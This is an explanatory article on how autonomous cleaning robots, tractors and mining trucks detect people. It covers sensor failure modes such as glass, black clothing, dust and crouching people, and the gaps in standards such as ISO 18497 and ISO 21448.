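Someone who runs a cleaning robot in a park or a railway station can't control who comes near it, as a warehouse manager can. The robot may meet a small child, a person leaning on a stick or somebody asleep on the floor. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) describes a three-year German project that tested two such cleaning robots and a stationary library robot. Experts in occupational safety and product certification adapted industrial test procedures for public places because they found few standards that applied there.

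### The park cleaner and the underpass cleaner

The park cleaner, made by Angsa, is about waist-high and searches lawns for cigarette butts and bottle caps. It detects people with a bumper and an RGB-D camera, which records colour and depth. Only the bumper is part of a safety function. The experts tested the camera as if a safety function depended on it, to learn what requirements such a function would have to meet in public spaces.

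They used stand-ins to avoid endangering anyone. Two represent a five-year-old child, and two represent objects that a robot could knock over with serious results.

| Stand-in | Shape | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Standing child | Cylinder 53 cm high and 12 cm wide, on a 47 cm lower part that tapers to 4.5 cm | Molleton (a cloth that reflects little light) or denim |
| Squatting child | Cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm wide | Molleton or denim |
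| Hiking pole | Pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm wide | Molleton or denim |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | Pipe 55 cm long and 1.1 cm wide | Chrome |

The robot detected the objects "in most instances". Photographs of the test show that it detected the standing child and missed the grill leg. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not report separate results for the squatting child or the pole, or the number of attempts.

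A robot that misses a grill leg can tip over a lit grill and scatter embers, and one that pushes away a hiking pole can make the pole's owner fall. Both can happen without the robot touching a person. A bumper offers little protection because it reacts only on contact, and a light pole may give way before the bumper triggers.

The camera was not safety-rated. Nobody had shown how reliably the camera and its software would stop the robot, so the safety argument could not rely on them, however well they performed on the day. The argument had to assume that the robot would sometimes hit people, so the experts measured how hard. They drove it at 0.3 metres per second into four devices that yield like human tissue. Under remote control, the robot drove faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. If the body part yields like a spring, the peak force rises in proportion to speed, so the bumper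 protects people only if the robot stays within the speed limit in every operating mode.

The underpass cleaner, an Adlatus sweeper with a certified laser scanner at the front, worked in a closed-off part of the underpass at Ulm's main station. In a test that followed IEC 63327, the standard for commercial floor-cleaning machines, it stopped in time for a black cylinder. It also stopped at the edge of a staircase and when somebody pressed the emergency stop. The experts checked only these functions and did not calculate how reliably the control system performs them.

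These samples are small and come from one evaluation day per robot. Even ten successful stops in a row would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The park test was outdoors, on artificial grass over concrete, so it provides no direct evidence about indoor lighting or floors.

The panel did not repeat the safety tests when the robots moved to a public lawn in Munich and the working underpass in 2025, on the grounds that nobody had changed the robots. But the tests were not only for faults in the robots. They also covered triggering conditions, which come from the surroundings, and the surroundings had changed. It is also hard to check that the robots were unchanged, because they were under continuous development and nobody systematically recorded their software versions.

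### What a black cylinder can stand for

The standard test pieces come from industrial safety standards. IEC 61496-3, which covers laser scanners and similar devices, specifies cylinders and cones that represent whole bodies, lower limbs or other body parts. Memmesheimer and colleagues list three surfaces for them: black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers; white material that reflects 80% to 90%; and retroreflective material, which sends light straight back to its source. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, specifies two cylinders that reflect 2% to 6%, one representing a standing person and the other a person lying down.

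The black corduroy tests whether the scanner can detect a weak return. White material that reflects 80% of the light returns 44 times as much as the corduroy. The return from a matt surface weakens with the square of distance, so a scanner that can just detect the white material at 40 metres can't detect the corduroy beyond about 6 metres. The retroreflective surface tests whether a very strong return overloads the receiver. Testers can't choose worst-case clothing by eye, because most scanners use near-infrared light, and two coats that look equally black can reflect very different amounts of it. Part 3 of IEC 62998 therefore lists reflectance ranges for skin and clothes.

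The industrial test pieces are based on healthy working adults who know the risks of their workplace. They leave out children, older people who can't step aside quickly, groups of people, walking aids, and shiny or very thin objects such as the grill leg. IEC 62998 and an ISO/IEC guide on child safety do cover children, and IEC 63327 at least mentions that cleaning robots work among crowds.

The cylinder is also a poor test of learned perception, because a detector trained on photographs of people cannot be expected to classify a cloth-covered cylinder as a person. Even if it did, that would not show that it can recognise a crouching child. Testers would need dummies with realistic bodies and clothes, in many postures.

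### Glass and mirrors

Lidar measures distance by timing laser light to an object and back. A typical laser scanner sweeps one horizontal plane, while a 3D lidar also scans in many directions above and below that plane. Both need some of the light to return. A matt wall scatters light in all directions, so part of it always reaches the sensor. Glass lets most of the light through and reflects the rest like a mirror, so the reflection returns to the sensor only if the beam hits the pane almost at a right angle.

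In *Material Identification of Scanned Objects Based on the Classification of the Laser*, Słomiany, Dybała and colleagues (2026) measured how material and beam angle affect the strength of the laser return on a common robot scanner. They placed white cardboard, polished steel and a 7-millimetre glass pane at distances from 0.5 to 5.6 metres and recorded 1,000 scans at each distance. The return from the cardboard weakened gradually as the beam moved away from perpendicular. The glass gave the strongest return of the three when the beam was perpendicular, but almost none at larger angles.

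Glass is harder to detect when there is a wall behind it, because many scanners report only the strongest return. According to *Locating Transparent Objects to Millimetre Accuracy* (2019), a pane reflects only about 8% of the light, and with a matt wall 1 metre behind it, the pane may register only within a 0.25-degree range of angles. At 2 metres, that is a strip about 9 millimetres wide. A robot that approaches a glass door at an angle may get no return from the glass and treat the doorway as open.

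Mirrors and shiny panes can also make a lidar scanner report objects where there are none. The beam bounces off the surface, hits something else and returns by the same route, and the scanner places that object behind the surface. In *Real-Time Structural Detection for Indoor Navigation from 3D LiDAR Using Bird's-Eye-View Images* (2026), large glass surfaces in a corridor produced a phantom corridor beside the real one. *3DRef* (2024) confirms that glass and mirrors yield more direct returns when beams strike them head-on and more reflections when beams arrive at a shallow angle.

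Cameras can help because door frames, handles and reflections reveal glass in an image. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) outline panes with a trained image model and work out where each pane stands from lidar returns off the surrounding structure. They drove a robot 2.1 kilometres through nine indoor and outdoor scenes, then ran several methods on the recordings. Without glass detection, some planned routes went through panes. With a panoramic camera, their method found 85% of the glass at some point during the drives.

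For a safety engineer, the more important figure is the share of nearby glass on the map at any given moment, which was 89% within 2 metres of the robot. A competing camera-only method reached 98%, but it also wrongly marked an average of 290 one-metre cells as obstacles, compared with 15 for GlassGuard. A robot with that many false obstacles would hardly move. Guo and colleagues measured map quality, not collisions, but a robot whose map misses 11% of the nearby glass still needs a bumper or another sensor.

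### Thin, low and overhanging objects

A scanner takes readings at separate angles, so a thin object can stand between two of them. The inexpensive scanner on a prototype wheelchair in Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, takes 3,000 readings a second and delivers a scan about every 90 milliseconds, so its readings are about 1.3 degrees apart, or 4.7 centimetres at a distance of 2 metres. If the beam's width is ignored, the beam would hit the 1.1-centimetre grill leg in only about one scan in four, and the leg's chrome surface would deflect much of that light away from the scanner.

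The grill leg is also hard for a camera to detect. A typical depth camera spreads 640 pixels over an 86-degree view, so the leg is less than two pixels wide at 2 metres. Stereo software compares patches of several pixels and may assign the leg the depth of the lawn behind it.

A scanner that sweeps a single plane also misses everything above and below it. Scanning 20 centimetres above the floor, it detects the legs of a table but not the tabletop, so a tall robot can drive into the edge. The scan can also pass over an outstretched arm. People lying on the floor are a known problem for horizontally mounted lidar in general, according to *PERAL* (2025), which describes a ball-shaped robot that tilts its lidar up and down as it rolls. In a test hall, the tilting produced enough returns from near the floor to map a human-sized dummy lying there.

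To detect objects close to the floor, *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) proposes projecting a line of light about 50 centimetres from the robot and using a camera to detect breaks in it. The researchers placed shoes, body parts, tools and factory components on the line in four orientations. The system missed fewer than 5% of them, mostly outside the region where it works best. The tests used ordinary laboratory light, and direct sun could wash out the line.

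### Retroreflective vests

The strips on a high-visibility vest return light to its source, which makes the wearer easy to see in headlights, but the return can be too strong for lidar. An overloaded receiver may report a wrong distance, or light may spill into neighbouring readings and hide whatever is beside the vest. A worker in a vest could make a colleague standing alongside in dark clothes harder to detect.

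The strips can also help a robot detect people. The orchard robot in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) detects people by the strips' strong returns. The calculated range for guaranteed detection was 3.6 metres, and tests matched it closely. The robot needs at most 1.4 metres to stop, and no orchard object caused a false alarm. This method depends on people wearing vests, which an employer can require in an orchard or a warehouse, but passengers in a station underpass won't be wearing them.

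### Depth cameras, sunlight and lamps

The two main kinds of depth camera are time-of-flight and stereo. Many time-of-flight cameras emit light whose brightness rises and falls in a regular wave, and they calculate distance from how far the returning wave lags. A stereo camera calculates distance by comparing two images taken from slightly different positions. An active stereo camera also projects an infrared pattern, which gives it features to compare on plain walls.

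Time-of-flight cameras misjudge distances in corners, where some light reaches an object directly and some bounces off a wall first. The two returning waves add up to a single shifted wave, from which the camera calculates the wrong distance (*HaloTouch*, 2025). Suppose the wave repeats 20 million times a second, a person stands 2 metres away, and the light that bounced off the wall arrives half as strong as the direct light, with a delay that corresponds to 3 metres. The camera then reports 2.32 metres, and a robot that relies on this reading starts to brake 32 centimetres too late.

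Stereo cameras lose accuracy quickly with distance. *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) reports a calibration in which depth uncertainty is about 6 millimetres at 1 metre and 10 centimetres at 5 metres. Polished floors cause much larger errors because they reflect or distort the projected infrared pattern. This leaves holes and spikes in the depth image, which can make obstacles appear where there are none or make blocked floor look clear.

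Tsai trained a small neural network to estimate how far each pixel's depth can be trusted. The robot ignores pixels that score below a threshold. When it ignores a pixel, the map keeps what it had before for that spot or marks it as unknown, and the robot does not drive into unknown space. If more than 40% of the pixels are unreliable, the robot's top speed drops from 0.5 to 0.15 metres per second.

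In runs of about 10 metres past polished floors, glass walls and glossy tiles in severe glare, the robot collided 14 times in 98 trials without the method and once in 105 trials with it. The difference is too large to be chance, but the 105 runs cover only about a kilometre, and one collision per kilometre would be unacceptable for a cleaning robot. The method's treatment of unknown space is the part most worth copying, because it applies to any sensor and does not depend on how good the network is.

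Sunlight through an open door affects nearly every optical sensor. It contains near-infrared light, which can overwhelm the signal of a lidar or the pattern projected by a stereo camera. An ordinary camera that adjusts its exposure to the doorway will record a person in front of the doorway as a dark outline, because full sun can be 500 times as bright as an aisle lit at 200 lux. Some sensors depend on the light staying as it was at calibration. *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025) tested a method for robot arms at four light levels, with 100 measurements at each. Moderate changes in light did no harm, but the researchers call the method impractical for a robot that moves from indoors into sunlight, because of false alarms.

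Flickering lamps can cause consecutive missed detections. Many lamps on a 50-hertz supply dim 100 times a second, by more than the eye notices, and a camera with a very short exposure may catch the dim phase. At 30 frames a second, the frames fall at three different points in the lamp's cycle, so every third frame may be dark. At 25 frames a second, every frame falls at the same point, so a camera that catches the dim phase keeps catching it until its timing drifts. Flicker is therefore another way the independence assumption behind PROTECT's nine-frame argument can fail. A longer exposure or flicker-free lamps solve the problem.

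### Interference, dust and steam

Sensors can also interfere with each other. Słomiany and colleagues note that a scanner may register outside light with a wavelength close to its own. Another robot's laser is one such source. Time-of-flight cameras that use the same wave frequency can corrupt each other's distance measurements. The risk is greatest when two robots face each other in a narrow passage, where accurate distances matter most. Manufacturers can give each unit a different frequency or pulse pattern, and software can wait for a second scan before it accepts a reading. Two active stereo cameras can usually operate together, since a second infrared pattern only adds texture to the scene.

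Dust and steam scatter light. A thick cloud can reflect enough light to look like a solid object, so the robot stops unnecessarily. It can also weaken the lidar beam so much that the sensor fails to detect a person behind the cloud. Cleaning robots produce dust themselves, and steam comes from hot water or through open kitchen doors.

Chandra and colleagues recorded 2,025 lidar scans with their wheelchair prototype in clear air, water mist and airborne dust, and with the scanner's opening partly obstructed. In the worst condition, the scanner still delivered an average of 76.6% as many returns from the area ahead as in clear air, and no scan lost that area completely. This is encouraging, but the measure counts returns, not detected people, and some of the returns may come from the mist. A person still produces plenty of returns if the loss is spread evenly, but if dirt on the cover blocks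 23% of a 90-degree sector in one piece, the gap is 74 centimetres wide at a distance of 2 metres, enough to hide somebody. IEC 62998 requires manufacturers to examine such pollution, but an operator still has to clean the cover.

### People who crouch, lie down or stand behind something

A learned detector has all these optical problems. It can also miss people in unusual postures, as PROTECT's did, because its training images show few such people. In MS COCO, a large public image collection that many developers use, about 85% of the people are upright, according to *HitoMi-Cam* (2025).

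Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, used simulated building sites to measure how posture affects the detection of people. They rendered 200 scenes with standing people, then kept the same figures in the same places but gave them postures from real footage, including kneeling and bending. The share of the 968 people that the detector found fell by about 17 percentage points.

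A kneeling person also takes up less of the image, which might have explained the drop. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues selected 130 clearly separated people and shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones. The gap in this group narrowed only from 29 points to 18, so posture matters apart from size. The figures were computer-generated and the detector had learned from only 200 construction images, so the exact numbers will not apply to a commercial product. A second detector without that training lost about 15 points across all 968 people, which suggests that the effect is not limited to one model.

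Agarwal and colleagues also found a reason the problem persists. Their company, Gritt Robotics, collects training images with software that discards people whose joints it can't locate with confidence. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up only 84 of the 3,762 examples that remained. Four checks suggested that the filter rejects these postures more often than others, though nobody has confirmed this by hand. The filter is meant to improve the data, but it may remove the people the detector most needs to learn from. They propose keeping an image for training if the box around the person is right, even when the estimate of the joints is poor.

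Adding other kinds of sensors does not solve this. Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, recorded people indoors and outdoors, by day and at night, with a 3D lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They trained ten detectors on different combinations of these sensors, once with all the examples and once without the examples of people lying down. They scored the detectors from 0 to 100, and both misses and false alarms lowered the score.

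When trained on all the examples, the detectors scored between 1.6 and 23.8 on people lying down, compared with 41 to 71 on people walking. Without people lying down in the training data, every detector scored 0.3 or less on them, whatever sensors it used. The overall score barely reflected this, falling only from 65.4 to 62.4 for the best detector, which used all three sensors.

Two details make this result less worrying for a cleaning robot. The score counts a detection only if the predicted box fits the person fairly closely, but a robot could stop for a badly fitting box. The tests also covered distances of 5 to 30 metres, while a slow cleaning robot mostly needs to detect people within a few metres. The lidar received light from the people lying down, since Kramer and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than five lidar points. A simple rule that stops the robot for any solid object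 in its path could have used those points. The failure was in classifying them, which is a strong argument for keeping such a rule underneath a learned detector.

Partly hidden people are similarly hard to detect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that pedestrian detectors' miss rates rise on average by 21.1 percentage points when the lower body is hidden, 12.2 when the upper body is hidden and 4.7 when the head is hidden. The detectors were for street scenes, where parked cars hide people's legs. Indoors, luggage, counters and cleaning trolleys do the same.

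### Which failures two sensors share

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists triggering conditions for an outdoor robot with four lidars. For each condition, such as heavy fog, it gives the cause, consequence and remedy. It also includes severity and exposure ratings, which depend on the site. The table below applies the same idea to an indoor cleaning robot.

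| Condition | Effect on sensors | Hazardous behaviour | Countermeasure | Sensors that share the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass door | Light passes through or reflects away | Robot drives into the door | Ultrasound, stickers on the glass, mapped no-go zones | Lidar, time-of-flight and stereo cameras |
| Mirror or polished floor | Objects appear in the wrong place; holes in depth image | Robot hits the mirror or swerves | Treat doubtful space as unknown | Lidar, time-of-flight and stereo cameras |
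| Black clothing | Weak return | Robot brakes late | Tests with 1.8% material, lower speed | Lidar and time-of-flight cameras |
| Thin pole or leg | Object falls between readings or covers too few pixels | Robot knocks it over | Finer resolution, lower speed, sensitive bumper | Lidar and depth cameras |
| Tabletop or arm outside the scan plane | No reading | Robot hits it | Second scan plane or depth camera | All scanners at the same height |
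| Retroreflective vest | Overloaded receiver | Wrong distance, hidden neighbour | Tests with retroreflective pieces | Lidar and time-of-flight cameras |
| Dust or steam | Scattered and weakened light | False stop, or late braking for a person behind the cloud | Radar, lower speed, clean covers | All optical sensors |
| Sun through a door | Drowned signal, dark outlines | Missed person in the doorway | Shading, optical filters, lower speed | Lidar, depth and colour cameras |
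| Lamp flicker | Dark frames in a regular pattern | Run of missed detections | Longer exposure, better lamps | Cameras under the same lamps |
| Another robot's sensor | False or wrong distances | False stop or late braking | Different frequencies or pulse patterns | Sensors of the same type |
| Crouching or lying person | Detector does not recognise the posture | Robot does not stop | More such examples, stop for any object | All detectors trained on the same examples |
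| Person behind luggage | Only part of the body in view | Robot brakes late when the person steps out | Lower speed near obstacles, sensors at other positions | All sensors mounted together |

Suppose a lidar and a depth camera each miss one person in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 approaches. If half of each sensor's misses come from steam that blinds both, both miss the same person at least once in 200 approaches, fifty times as often.

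It therefore helps to pair lidar with a sensor that doesn't use light of a similar wavelength. Ultrasound reflects well from glass, though soft clothing absorbs some of it. Radar's millimetre waves pass through steam that blocks a laser, because the droplets are tiny compared with the wavelength. However, radar has difficulty detecting people who don't move. In one example from *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026), the manufacturer's processing missed a motionless person on the floor whom the researchers' method detected.

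## Autonomous tractors and off-road machines

A tractor in a maize field has to tell people from plants. It can't stop for every solid object, as the cleaning robot does, because maize is solid too. Its safety therefore depends on learned perception, a dependence that indoor robots can often avoid.

These machines are closer in size and speed to cars than to warehouse robots, and a loaded mining truck can weigh several hundred tonnes. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* describes a trial of a robot that the German manufacturers Krone and LEMKEN developed together. The robot is 5.5 metres long and 3 metres wide and drove at up to 20 km/h. At that speed, a machine that takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 7.9 metres to stop, or 13.1 metres if wet soil halves the deceleration.

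Unlike cars, these machines mostly work on land without through traffic, where hours can pass before anyone comes near. However, the danger zones around driverless farm machines are generally accessible to the public, according to *Driverless*, which sets out a position adopted in July 2025 by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety experts in standardisation. A walker may follow a dog into the crop without the farmer knowing.

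The surroundings also change more than a warehouse does. Maize grows from bare soil to above head height in one season, and a tractor working dry ground raises dust that blinds its sensors. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* therefore describes operational design domains as not yet advanced enough for off-road use. Even a simple off-road site leads to a vast set of rules. Fraunhofer IESE suggests sorting the conditions into six layers borrowed from road vehicles: the ground, infrastructure, temporary changes such as a fallen tree, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. The layers make developers less likely to forget a whole category, but they don't reduce the number of combinations of conditions.

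### What ISO 18497 leaves open

In 2024 ISO replaced its 2018 standard for automated farm machines with a four-part series, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (ISO 18497). The series excludes forestry and public roads. Two older families of standards, ISO 25119 for farm machines and ISO 19014 for earth-moving machines, cover faults in control systems.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves to a SOTIF analysis |
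|---|---|---|
| ISO 18497-1 | Design principles and vocabulary for the machine | The conditions that a particular machine can handle |
| ISO 18497-2 | Systems that protect people and obstacles from contact | Which causes of missed detection matter on this machine, and how much they matter |
| ISO 18497-3 | Systems that keep the machine inside its operating zone | Who else may be in the zone |
| ISO 18497-4 | Verification and validation | How much testing is enough, and what to do about unknown scenarios |
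| ISO 25119 | Faults in farm machines' control systems, from concept to production and modification | People missed by a working sensor |
| ISO 19014 | Faults in earth-moving machines' control systems | People missed by a working sensor |

Part 2 comes closest to ISO 21448. Its final draft lists eighteen typical reasons why a machine detects a person late or not at all. A few are ordinary faults, such as an erratic power supply. Most would count as triggering conditions under ISO 21448, including crops or dust in front of the person, direct sun, clothes the same colour as the background, and uneven ground that tilts the scanner. A second list gives reasons for misclassification, including inadequate training or validation of the model. A developer could use both lists as a first draft of the analysis under clause 7 of ISO 21448.

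The draft then requires designers to prevent missed, late and wrong detections, but it also states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. Prevention can therefore never be complete, and a developer needs to know how many misses are acceptable. Part 4, the natural place for such a limit, names five verification methods (inspection, measurement, test, simulation and analysis) and requires two of them for obstacle detection, but its requirements set no number of trials and no maximum acceptable miss rate. For validation, an assessor evaluates whether the tests were appropriate, whether the risk has fallen as intended under ISO 12100, and whether the control system has reached its performance level under ISO 25119 or ISO 13849. Of these, only the performance level, which concerns faults, has a fixed scale.

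ISO intends the series as a basis for standards on particular machines, which could set such limits. KAN reports that occupational safety representatives still find the new documents unsatisfactory.

*Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (2024), a study from Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences and the sensor maker SICK, proposes a way to fill the gap with IEC 62998. Testers move a dummy in and out of the area a sensor must monitor. The sensor's "reliability" score is the share of positions inside the area at which it detects the dummy, and its "availability" score is the share of positions outside at which it does not report a detection. In an invented example, a sensor scores 84% for reliability and 91% for availability, so it misses the dummy at about one in six positions inside the area. The researchers want standards to specify the score required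 for each performance level. Until standards do so, manufacturers can't tell whether a measured score is good enough.

### Kumar and Bagalwadi's adaptation of ISO 21448

In *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles* (2025), Kumar and Bagalwadi apply the car standard, ISO 21448, directly to functional insufficiencies and misuse in driverless mining trucks. They use ISO 19014 and IEC 61508 for system failures. In an earlier abstract of the paper, *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF Analysis for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles* (2025), they explain that they adapted ISO 21448 because off-highway vehicles had no SOTIF standard of their own. The standard ISO is drafting for earth-moving machines could help mines but not farms.

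According to the abstracts, Kumar and Bagalwadi break a hazardous event down by how a SOTIF hazard arises and leads to harm. They then derive focused tests, calculate the probability of harm and compare it with the acceptable risk. The abstracts give no numbers, so the example below uses invented ones to follow the same steps for a haul truck that fails to brake for a stationary pickup in its path.

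| Step in the event | Invented figure | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| A pickup stops on the haul road in a truck's path | 50 times a year | Traffic records from the mine |
| Thick dust lies between the two | 1 time in 20 | Dust measurements along the road |
| The detector misses the pickup until it is too late to brake | 1 time in 10 | Trials with an empty pickup in dust |
| The pickup's driver can't get out of the way | 1 time in 2 | Exercises with drivers |
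| The collision causes a serious injury | 1 time in 2 | Crash analysis |

Multiplying the figures gives 0.0625 serious injuries a year, or one every 16 years. If the mine accepts one every 1,000 years from this event, the risk has to fall by a factor of about 60. The developer could achieve this by lowering the individual figures. Watering the road reduces the dust, adding a radar reduces missed detections, and building a lay-by reduces the number of pickups that stop on the road.

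The breakdown also makes testing practical. A developer can stage a hundred approaches in dust and measure a miss rate near one in ten, whereas observing one rare accident would take thousands of years of driving. This is probably the method's main attraction for makers of mining trucks, whose fleets are far smaller than carmakers'.

The multiplication is valid only if each figure takes the earlier steps into account. Pickup drivers may stop because they can't see through the dust. If half of all stops happen in thick dust, rather than one in twenty, the estimated rate is ten times as high, or one serious injury every 1.6 years. In that case, a developer who measured how often the road is dusty, but not how often it is dusty when pickups stop, would underestimate the rate.

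The calculation also covers only the event the analyst wrote down. A mine might meet its criterion for dust and then have an accident because the perception system mistook a muddy pickup for the road bank. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 calls for evidence about such unknown scenarios, and breaking down known events can't provide it.

### Lee's monitor for bad camera images

Dirt, fog and glare can degrade a camera's performance without breaking it, and a machine that detected this could slow down or stop. Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2024) propose such a monitor for farm machines in *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality*. It uses the camera image to estimate the confidence that the camera can safely carry out a specific detection task. If the confidence falls below a set threshold, the monitor can alert an operator or trigger an action by the machine.

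The monitor thus has to predict whether the detector will work on an image, not whether the image looks good. A detector may work on a dull image and fail on one with a few raindrops in the wrong place. The training labels should therefore reflect the detector's performance, and a developer who replaces the detector may have to label the images again. In *ICRA 2025* (2025), an interview published by TUM MIRMI, the robotics institute at the Technical University of Munich, the team says that the relationship between image quality and the detector's performance is complex and hard to model, and that realistic bad images were hard to generate.

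Lee and colleagues report a validation accuracy of about 90%. Accuracy combines two kinds of error with different consequences. If the monitor accepts an unsafe image, the machine keeps driving with a camera that may not show a person, while rejecting a safe image makes the machine slow or stop unnecessarily. A monitor that accepted every image would also be 90% accurate on a set in which one image in ten was unsafe, but it would detect none of the unsafe images.

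Later versions did better. In *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (2025), Lee and colleagues tested their monitor on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed. It classified them as safe or unsafe with 97.6% to 98.9% accuracy, or about 18 to 38 errors. They also designed this version to cope with images unlike those in the training data. The version the team presented at a robotics conference in 2025 reached about 98% accuracy in predefined hazardous scenarios.

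Suppose a tractor works 1,000 hours a year and its camera is unfit for use during 10 of them. A monitor that misses 10% of that unfit time lets the tractor drive for an hour with a bad camera, while one that misses 2% reduces this to 12 minutes. But if the better monitor also rejects 2% of good images, it raises false alarms during about 20 of the remaining 990 hours. Two out of three alarms would then be false, which would give the owner a reason to bypass the monitor.

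The developer can reduce false alarms by requiring several bad images in a row before raising an alarm. This works well for dirt on the lens, which stays until somebody wipes it off, but less well for glare. A tractor that turns into low sun at 20 km/h travels nearly 17 metres during a three-second wait for confirmation.

The right response to an alarm depends on the machine and the site. An alert is of little use if the supervisor is at the other end of the farm. Stopping is usually safe on level ground, but Fraunhofer IESE points out that a robot climbing a hill can't easily stop. No response can help if the monitor raises no alarm because the image is clear, even though a row of maize is hiding a person.

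### People hidden by crops and terrain

A crop can hide a person from every camera on a machine. For example, a child might be lying across a tractor's path in wheat 80 centimetres high, in a flattened patch 60 centimetres wide. If the child's body rises 25 centimetres from the ground and the camera is 2.5 metres up at the front of the tractor, the wheat hides the child completely until the camera is about 1.9 metres from the patch. At 20 km/h the tractor needs 7.9 metres to stop, so even a perfect detector would detect the child too late. At 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h), the tractor needs 1.7 metres and could just stop in time.

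If a person walks out of tall maize 4 metres ahead of the machine, the machine can stop in time only at speeds below about 13 km/h. A better detector can shorten the half-second reaction time, but it can't detect a person hidden by the leaves.

Terrain also hides people. Someone behind the crest of a hill is out of view, and rough ground makes the machine pitch, which tilts its sensors up and down. If a scanner half a metre above the ground tilts up by 3 degrees, its beam is 1.3 metres high at a distance of 15 metres and passes over a small child. With a downward tilt of 3 degrees, the beam hits the ground after about 9.5 metres, and the software may report the soil as an obstacle.

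Several approaches help with people who are partly visible. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) describes one, a detector for a slow weeding rover, trained only on 5,400 images of rapeseed fields without obstacles. It treats anything that doesn't look like a normal field as an obstacle, so it doesn't need examples of people in every posture. This resembles the cleaning robot's rule, with "solid object" replaced by "not crop". The test used 10,800 images from rapeseed and maize fields, with obstacles such as tarpaulins, fence posts and hoses. People appeared only occasionally, so the test provides little evidence about how often the rover would miss one. The rover's top speed of 1.2 metres per second is also far below a tractor's.

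Fraunhofer IESE suggests that a machine should predict what it will perceive next and treat a wrong prediction as a warning. If a person walks into the maize and disappears from the detector's output, a tractor should act as if the person is still there rather than speed up. This works only if the detector picked up the person before the crop hid them.

### Dummies, test stands and real machines

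No certification process for driverless farm machines is internationally recognized, according to *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025), which compares test protocols from Japan and France. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (2021) describes a third approach, an outdoor test stand that Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues built on a German farm.

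| Test | Stand-in for a person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese tractor test | Standard obstacle meant to represent a seated person | In front of and behind the tractor |
| French ARPA 1 | The same obstacle | Undisturbed surroundings |
| French ARPA 2 | The same obstacle, standing still | Fog and rain in a chamber |
| French ARPA 4 | Heated child dummy, standing or lying in two directions | In the field or between orchard rows |
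| German test stand | Child dummy in black cotton, standing or moving | Natural weather, day and night, all year |

ARPA 4 comes closest to the case of the child in the wheat, but the protocols, as Piovaccari and colleagues describe them, test the hard conditions separately, with fog in one test and a lying child in another. KAN wants test dummies that can represent adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, lying or kneeling. None of the tests in the table includes a kneeling person, although people often kneel to repair a hose or pull weeds.

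Meltebrink and colleagues designed their stand to expose sensors to whatever weather occurs, because nobody can plan for every combination of conditions. Eight manufacturers supplied 15 systems, including lidars, radars, ultrasonic sensors and two kinds of depth camera. The stand is between a silo and a cultivated field, where silage particles and summer dust reach the sensors. This method is closer than the usual tests to the search for unknown scenarios under clause 11 of ISO 21448, though only the weather and the dust vary. The dummy keeps the same shape, and no crop grows between it and the sensors.

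Meltebrink and colleagues started from a dummy of a child aged six or seven that carmakers use to test emergency braking. Its clothes reflect 40% to 60% of near-infrared light, which makes it too easy a target for a lidar that has to protect people from a driverless machine, so the researchers dressed it in black cotton that reflects less than 2%. The dummy moves at up to 2.3 metres per second, although they cite a source in which five-year-old boys run at up to 3.5. With the sensors approaching at 2 metres per second, the dummy can cross the 5.75-metre length of the test area in 1.3 seconds.

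They built the stand for a driverless feed mixer from the German company Strautmann, which they considered one of the farm robots closest to market in 2021. The mixer has defined operating limits and a top speed of 2 metres per second, and Strautmann was developing a new safety concept with TÜV. With the braking figures used above, the mixer could stop within 1.7 metres. Its low speed makes sensing much easier than on the Krone and LEMKEN robot, which is nearly three times as fast and needs almost five times the distance to stop.

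KAN reports that climbing on and off accounts for at least half of all accidents with driver-operated farm machines, but it gives no count of accidents with driverless ones. A tractor without a driver avoids many of these climbing accidents, so it could reduce the total number of injuries even if it sometimes failed to detect a bystander. This would count in the tractor's favour under the principle that a function should prevent more harm than it causes. But the benefit goes to farm workers, while some of the new risk falls on walkers and children who gain nothing from the machine. A developer who relies on this principle should therefore set a separate limit on the risk to bystanders.

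### Whether to keep people out or detect them better

If nobody is in the operating zone, the machine can't hit anyone, whatever weaknesses the detector has, including those nobody has discovered. This protection works equally well in dust and sunshine, and no improvement in perception can provide it.

Part 3 of ISO 18497, "Autonomous operating zones", helps less with this than its title suggests. It covers systems that prevent the machine from leaving the zone, but excludes the zone itself, including its location and its physical or virtual boundaries. A virtual boundary on a satellite map keeps a tractor in the field but does not stop people from walking in.

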